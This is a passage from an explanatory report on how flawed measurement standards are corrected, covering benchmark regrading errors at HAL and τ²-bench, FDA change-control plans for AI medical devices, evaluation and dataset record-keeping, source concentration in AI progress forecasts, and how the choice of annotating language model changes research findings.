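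| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | A list of task fixes, with no warning about comparisons | Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom | Faulty check of the file type | No error message | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

Even a proper correction, such as the banking update, can make an old ranking obsolete. The developers announced the update, and no result that Liu regraded changed from a pass to a fail, but the update moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.

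In the airline files, 77 of 800 results changed, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. A reader who compared a regraded score with an old one could mistake the effect of the new criteria for a difference between models.

The telecom failure affected some τ²-bench tests in "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The regrading command detected this mode by checking for one agent name, but four files used a closely related name. The command therefore rebuilt their tests without the customer's tools, and every saved action that needed one of those tools failed. It printed a warning for each failure but still returned a score. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check caused the failure.

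### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. Within five weeks, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three on their own data and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, they describe the Generalist scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's, warn that some costs are too high, and explain that the records contain the grader's actions.

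As of November 3, HAL's maintainers had not changed the archived numbers or recalculated the costs. They had closed the code repository to changes in July. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by that date. A volunteer had written a fix for the telecom fault, but it wasn't yet part of the official code.

### Checks before publishing a regrade

Four inexpensive checks would have caught or limited these errors:

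1. Regrade a known sample with both the old and the new code. The old code should reproduce the published scores, and a person should examine the results that change under the new code. Liu reran HAL's grader on 1,951 conversations that it had already graded and got the original result every time. The same test on one of the four telecom files would have shown the collapse immediately.

2. Report the share of responses that the grader scored. If ungraded responses count as failures, the true score is between the published score and that score plus the ungraded share. With a score of 30% and 51% graded, Generalist's true score could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%.

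3. Publish the result for each item before and after the regrade. An average can hide changes that cancel out, as many did in the airline files. The τ²-bench developers published before-and-after scores for the banking update, and for a later release they put the old and new results on separate pages.

4. Fix the version of the scoring code and name it beside each score. The code should also stop when too many replayed actions fail, instead of printing warnings and returning a number.

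The first check needs a sample that includes every type of file and responses from every program. A sample of only Tool-Calling conversations would have shown HAL's grader working almost perfectly.

### Medical-device rules on retraining

Developers of medical devices can't always retrain a model and release it immediately. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an exception for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that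 the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. According to the December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind and accepting the same type of signal from a different make of equipment. A manufacturer whose model uses pulse oximeter readings could therefore prepare for better sensors by stating in advance which ones it will accept and how it will test them.

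A change in the labels is harder to accommodate. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for what a manufacturer treats as the correct answer in training and testing. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has an authorized plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. When it has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. By the same logic, a company that retrained an authorized retinal model on labels from the 2021 kidney formula would probably need a new submission too, unless its plan had described that change.

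The manufacturer must also set the criteria for success before it retrains. The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because several updates could each lose a little accuracy and still look acceptable compared with the previous version. If the new version doesn't meet the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

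The guidance also covers whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model, whether it will report results that differ enough to affect care, and whether it can restore the previous version. When an input has been revised, rerunning old data is the most direct way to find patients who have crossed a threshold as a result.

These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes. If a laboratory switches to a new kidney formula, a device's input changes while its software stays the same, and the manufacturer may not know. The manufacturer's monitoring might eventually detect the shift, and the FDA mentions this kind of data drift as a possible reason to retrain, but a message from the laboratory would be faster.

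Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for regulators that want to allow such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Who tells the people downstream

The FDA expects manufacturers to tell users about updates, for example through new instructions or a version history. Public benchmarks and datasets generally have no regulator that could require this, so it helps to divide the work according to what each party knows. The maintainer of a standard knows what changed and which versions have the fault, and should publish both, along with a conversion if one exists. The people who run each dependent system know how they used the standard and who relies on their results, so they should then test their own systems and inform their users.

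An organization with authority over everyone who used the old version can make sure they update their work, as OPTN did when it required every kidney program to check its waiting list. Without such an organization, people can keep using the old version for years, or switch to a new one without saying so. A clear version name, such as FrontierMath's "v2", helps readers tell which version a result relies on. Many papers that use UltraFeedback don't make clear which set of scores they used.

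HAL posts its warnings on its website, so they don't reach people who downloaded the records earlier or copied a score into a paper. Liu proposes adding a file to the archive that lists the known errors, the affected records and how to correct each error. Software could read this file automatically. The file would help only people who download the archive later, so maintainers should also contact the projects they know have used the archive.

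## Records and choices that make the next revision cheaper

A maintainer can list the records affected by an error only if people kept notes on how they produced each one. These notes take little effort to write while the work is being done, but are often impossible to reconstruct later.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google describe a model that has adapted to a miscalibrated input. If someone corrects the input without warning, the model's predictions get worse, as in the dosing example with a constant offset. A common remedy is to keep a frozen, numbered copy of the input until the model's developers are ready to switch. However, the frozen copy goes stale, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

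### Raw inputs, versions and item-level results

Of these measures, keeping raw inputs has the clearest evidence behind it, as the contrast between stored creatinine results and stored oximeter percentages shows. For a benchmark, the raw input is the model's full response. Evaluators can drop flawed questions with only a file of right and wrong marks, but they need the responses to regrade under a corrected answer key. HAL never graded some conversations, and Liu could replay them only because HAL had saved the agents' actions.

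Version numbers matter because one benchmark name can cover several measures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 reported for the same model, LLaMA 65B. The scores differ because the evaluators used different harnesses (the software that prompts a model and scores its answers). A reader who saw only one score would have no reason to suspect a 15-point gap.

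Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results. Each record has fields for who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional file holds the prompt, response and score for every question. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 overall results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project accepts incomplete records to avoid losing useful data. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results leave out at least one detail needed to rerun the test. The most common omission is the limit on output length, which is missing from 77% of results. That limit can greatly affect scores, because a model that reaches it before giving an answer gets no credit.

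*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish item-level results by default, and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Audits give good evidence that such data is useful. Truong and colleagues and Land and Bikel found wrong benchmark answers by comparing many models' results on each question. But some OpenEval datasets have results from only 11 models, far fewer than the 60 to 80 that Truong and colleagues recommend. Publishing questions and answers also makes it easier for developers to train on them, so full release may have to be delayed for benchmarks still in use.

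### Records of which dataset came from which

In 2021, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers how the data was collected and labeled, what it is for and how it will be maintained. People can read a datasheet, but software can't easily search thousands of them.

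Croissant, a newer format, puts similar information into a file that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it, and that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required it for dataset submissions in 2026. The equivalent for models is an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, license and the model it started from.

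Several studies have measured how much of this information exists. Arda and colleagues examined papers that describe popular datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, automatically generated bills of materials for models with more than 100 downloads. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted labels on nearly two million models, many of them rarely used, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) did the same for datasets.

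| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 602 dataset papers | 64% of Croissant's 30 fields documented, on average |
| Arda and colleagues | 88 of those papers | 43 describe a release and maintenance plan |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | 39% have dataset information |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1,922,385 models | 7% declare training datasets, 30% a base model |
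| *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* | 554,300 datasets | 13% state a task, 10% a language |

Searching these bills of materials for a flawed dataset would miss every dependent model among the 61% with no dataset information. Following a chain of dependencies is harder. If each of two links had a 39% chance of being recorded, independently of the other, a search could follow the whole chain only about 15% of the time. Even when a dataset's name is recorded, it may not identify which version a model used, as with UltraFeedback, which has several versions.

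A filled-in field can also be useless. Almost all of the generated bills of materials included a description of the model, but only 211 of those descriptions were meaningful. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which suggests that it doesn't extract that information properly.

Language models can reduce the work of writing dataset records. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft Croissant records from dataset papers for about 13 cents each. The drafts scored 0.98 out of 1 on the dataset's uses but only 0.61 on its maintenance plan, so people still need to check them. A model that reads only the paper also can't supply information the paper omits.

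None of these studies tests whether the records helped anyone find what depended on a flawed dataset. The main argument for keeping them is that the alternative, tracing datasets through citations, works badly, as Peng and colleagues found when they tried it with withdrawn datasets.

### A maintainer who can correct the record

Every Eval Ever's named maintainers make the final decision in disputes. Nobody can change a record after the project accepts it, so maintainers handle errors through separate corrections and retractions. Anyone who used the old number can still find it. The project keeps both LLaMA scores because each is a valid result for its harness. The EvalEval Coalition also asks users to report wrong numbers through a public issue tracker or a correction link on each record.

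These arrangements show that a channel for corrections exists, but not how well it works. Liu's error reports are more informative, since HAL's maintainers responded and τ²-bench's maintainers had not responded by early November. The channel is useful only if someone has the time and authority to act on the corrections.

### Forecasts that rest on one set of tasks

Good records can also show how many findings depend on the same source. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones, but found that the public evidence couldn't support this and audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. It records each result, release or correction as a dated event and links results to a benchmark version and a source.

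Of the 71 events that report a substantive measurement, 52 (73.2%) come from one program run by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Costa calculates how many equally represented sources would give the same degree of concentration:

effective number of sources = 1 / Σ (each source's share)²

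METR's squared share is 0.732² = 0.536, and the other 15 sources raise the sum of squares to 0.542. The inverse of that sum is 1 / 0.542 = 1.85, so the 16 sources are about as concentrated as two equal ones.

The audit may overstate the concentration. It has METR results for 26 systems at two success rates, 50% and 80%, which would account for all 52 METR events. If each system's two results count as one, METR's share falls to 58% and the effective number of sources rises to about 2.9. Costa also chose the systems partly for the planned forecast, so the percentages don't describe all the evidence on AI progress.

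METR's results share tasks and methods, so they may also share errors. If METR had overestimated every human working time by a factor of two, every model's time horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Forecasters would still get the rate of growth right, but they would predict each milestone one doubling period too early. More measurements from the same program wouldn't reveal the mistake.

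Forecasts that relate ability to the computing power used in training have even less data to draw on. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a computing estimate and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed systems lack a computing estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters are public, has a time horizon.

Costa doesn't blame METR, whose careful records of its own changes made the audit possible. The remedy is for other groups to run similar tests on some of the same systems over several years.

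### How the choice of annotator changes a finding

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, and a model that many of them use becomes a shared standard. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested what happens to published findings when the model changes. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often two models disagree. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of its questions.

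Yang and Wang first reanalyzed a trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. In the original study, trained people scored the pupils' essays, and the estimated effect of the program was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays and repeated the analysis with each model's scores. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, so the largest was 84% greater than the smallest.

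Scores from all eight models showed a benefit, but a smaller one than the human raters' scores did, so averaging the eight estimates would not have recovered the original result. Random scoring errors may explain part of the shortfall, because effects of this kind are usually measured in standard deviations, and random errors shrink effects measured that way. A model's agreement with the human scores was a poor guide to how close its estimate would come. The model that agreed best, with a correlation of 0.73, gave a modest estimate, while the one with the largest and therefore closest estimate had a correlation of 0.65.

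The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to link Russian officials to good economic news than to bad. When Yang and Wang replaced the human labels with labels from eight models, some models reproduced this finding, but two reversed it. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items. The finding therefore depends on the annotator, but the reversal doesn't show which annotator is right, because the original labels came from crowd workers making difficult judgments.

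A simulation by Yang and Wang shows why high accuracy doesn't prevent this. They generated 10,000 patients and a drug with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds of a side effect, then labeled the patients' records in three ways.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

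The two more accurate annotators gave worse estimates, in opposite directions, because their errors depended on whether the patient took the drug.

The problem extends beyond two studies. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check this for each task.

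### What a second yardstick costs

The cheapest second measure is another language model. Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong but different models. This would have exposed the instability in the television study. It would not have exposed an error that all the models share, which is one possible explanation for the low estimates in the reading trial. *Two Wrongs, No Right* found that small models erred in different directions when they labeled tweets, with Zephyr, the chatbot trained on UltraFeedback, tending to avoid the harmful labels. Opposite errors are easier to catch because they make the models disagree.

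Human labels cost more and are more independent. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a small sample misses many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of all conclusions were wrong. A small set of human labels is therefore most useful when a false discovery would do more harm than a missed one.

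A second measure of an AI ability can be another benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many imperfect mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate than any one of them. Combining benchmarks helps with errors that differ between them, but not with errors they inherit from the same source, as several do from GSM8K and MATH.

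A second yardstick needn't cover every case. Suppose two measures of the same quantity differ by d on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of s. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

number of people measured both ways = 7.84 × (s / d)²

If d is 3 and s is 6, that is about 32 people. Detecting a difference of 3 between the offsets of two groups takes about 63 people in each group. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of people who may depend on the everyday measure, so a hospital can pay to use the better method on a sample first, and after that only on patients close to a threshold.

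### The case for leaving a flawed standard alone

Better records make revisions cheaper, but a revision still has costs, and some flawed standards may be better left alone.

One reason to keep the original ImageNet labels, even though many are wrong, is to compare models over time. A researcher comparing an image classifier from 2013 with one from 2026 needs to score both against the same labels, and nobody may have kept the older model's predictions to rescore against corrected labels.

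People also plan around stable rules. A transplant candidate whose waiting time starts at an eGFR of 20 would have reason to object if the formula changed every year. Frequent changes could also make people suspect that someone was choosing whichever version served their own interests.

When a standard is revised, everyone who runs a system that depends on it has to learn of the change, test their system and perhaps retrain it. A revision can also introduce new faults, as the τ²-bench regrade did, or disrupt models that had adapted to the old error.

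These arguments are much weaker when the error differs between groups, because the same people are harmed for as long as the standard stays in place, as Black patients were on the kidney transplant list. Scores in a long series can also be less comparable than they look if some systems earned points by repeating the answer key's mistakes, as happened on BIRD.

Leaving a flawed standard alone is reasonable when an audit shows that its error is much the same for everyone and that no important decision depends on a fixed threshold. The maintainer should still publish the known fault. If either condition is not met, it is usually better to correct the standard and keep the old version available under its own name for historical comparisons.

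### Linking the old version to the new one

Three practices can preserve much of the stability that people value while still allowing corrections.

**Parallel reporting** means publishing results under both versions for a period. Some laboratories did something similar when they printed eGFR both with and without the race term, so hospitals already had evidence when they later needed it for waiting-time corrections. But two numbers can confuse readers or let them pick the one they prefer, so a maintainer should announce which version counts and when the old one will end.

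**Scheduled revisions** let people prepare. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark that replaces a fixed share of its questions each round. The organizers would publish the retired questions for others to inspect, never reuse them for new scores, and adjust scores to keep results comparable across rounds. The researchers have built a prototype, but the proposal doesn't yet show that this works over many rounds. A schedule also shouldn't delay urgent corrections, such as one that affects drug doses.

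Gradual replacement makes distant versions harder to compare. If a fifth of the questions change each round, neighboring versions share 80% of their questions, but versions five rounds apart may share none. Researchers would have to link them through five comparisons between neighboring versions. If each comparison adds an independent error of 1 point, the total error is typically √5, or about 2.2 points. Keeping the same few secret questions in every round would reduce this error, although each use increases the risk that they leak.

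Wohnig and colleagues also warn against giving one team sole control of a private benchmark, because outsiders can't check which questions the team adds or drops. They want a network of reviewers to share control, though this would require more coordination.

**Overlap samples** are sets of people, blood samples or models measured under both versions of a standard. The laboratory that re-expressed the MDRD kidney formula relied on 253 stored blood samples. Links between AI benchmarks are usually based on far fewer cases.

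Costa compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, using seven models measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), where 1 would mean that every time horizon changed by the same factor. If the slope is right, a trend that doubles every six months on the old version doubles about every five months on the new one (4.3 to 5.9 months across the interval), with no change in the models. Anyone who joined old and new scores into one series could mistake part of this change for faster progress.

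Seven models are too few to measure the link well, because researchers would reliably notice only a slope that differed from 1 by about 25% or more. Costa estimates that they would need 31 models to detect a 10% difference, or fewer if they chose models with widely spread scores.

An overlap sample also can't make two different tests equivalent. MMLU-Pro has different questions and more answer options than MMLU. For the six models tested on both, the slope ranged from 0.98 to 1.98 depending on how Costa transformed the scores.

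The best time to collect an overlap sample is before the old version goes out of use. Once a company withdraws a model from service, nobody outside the company can run a new test on it. Costa therefore recommends repeating each test on a fixed panel of open-weight models, which researchers can store and run again whenever a benchmark changes.
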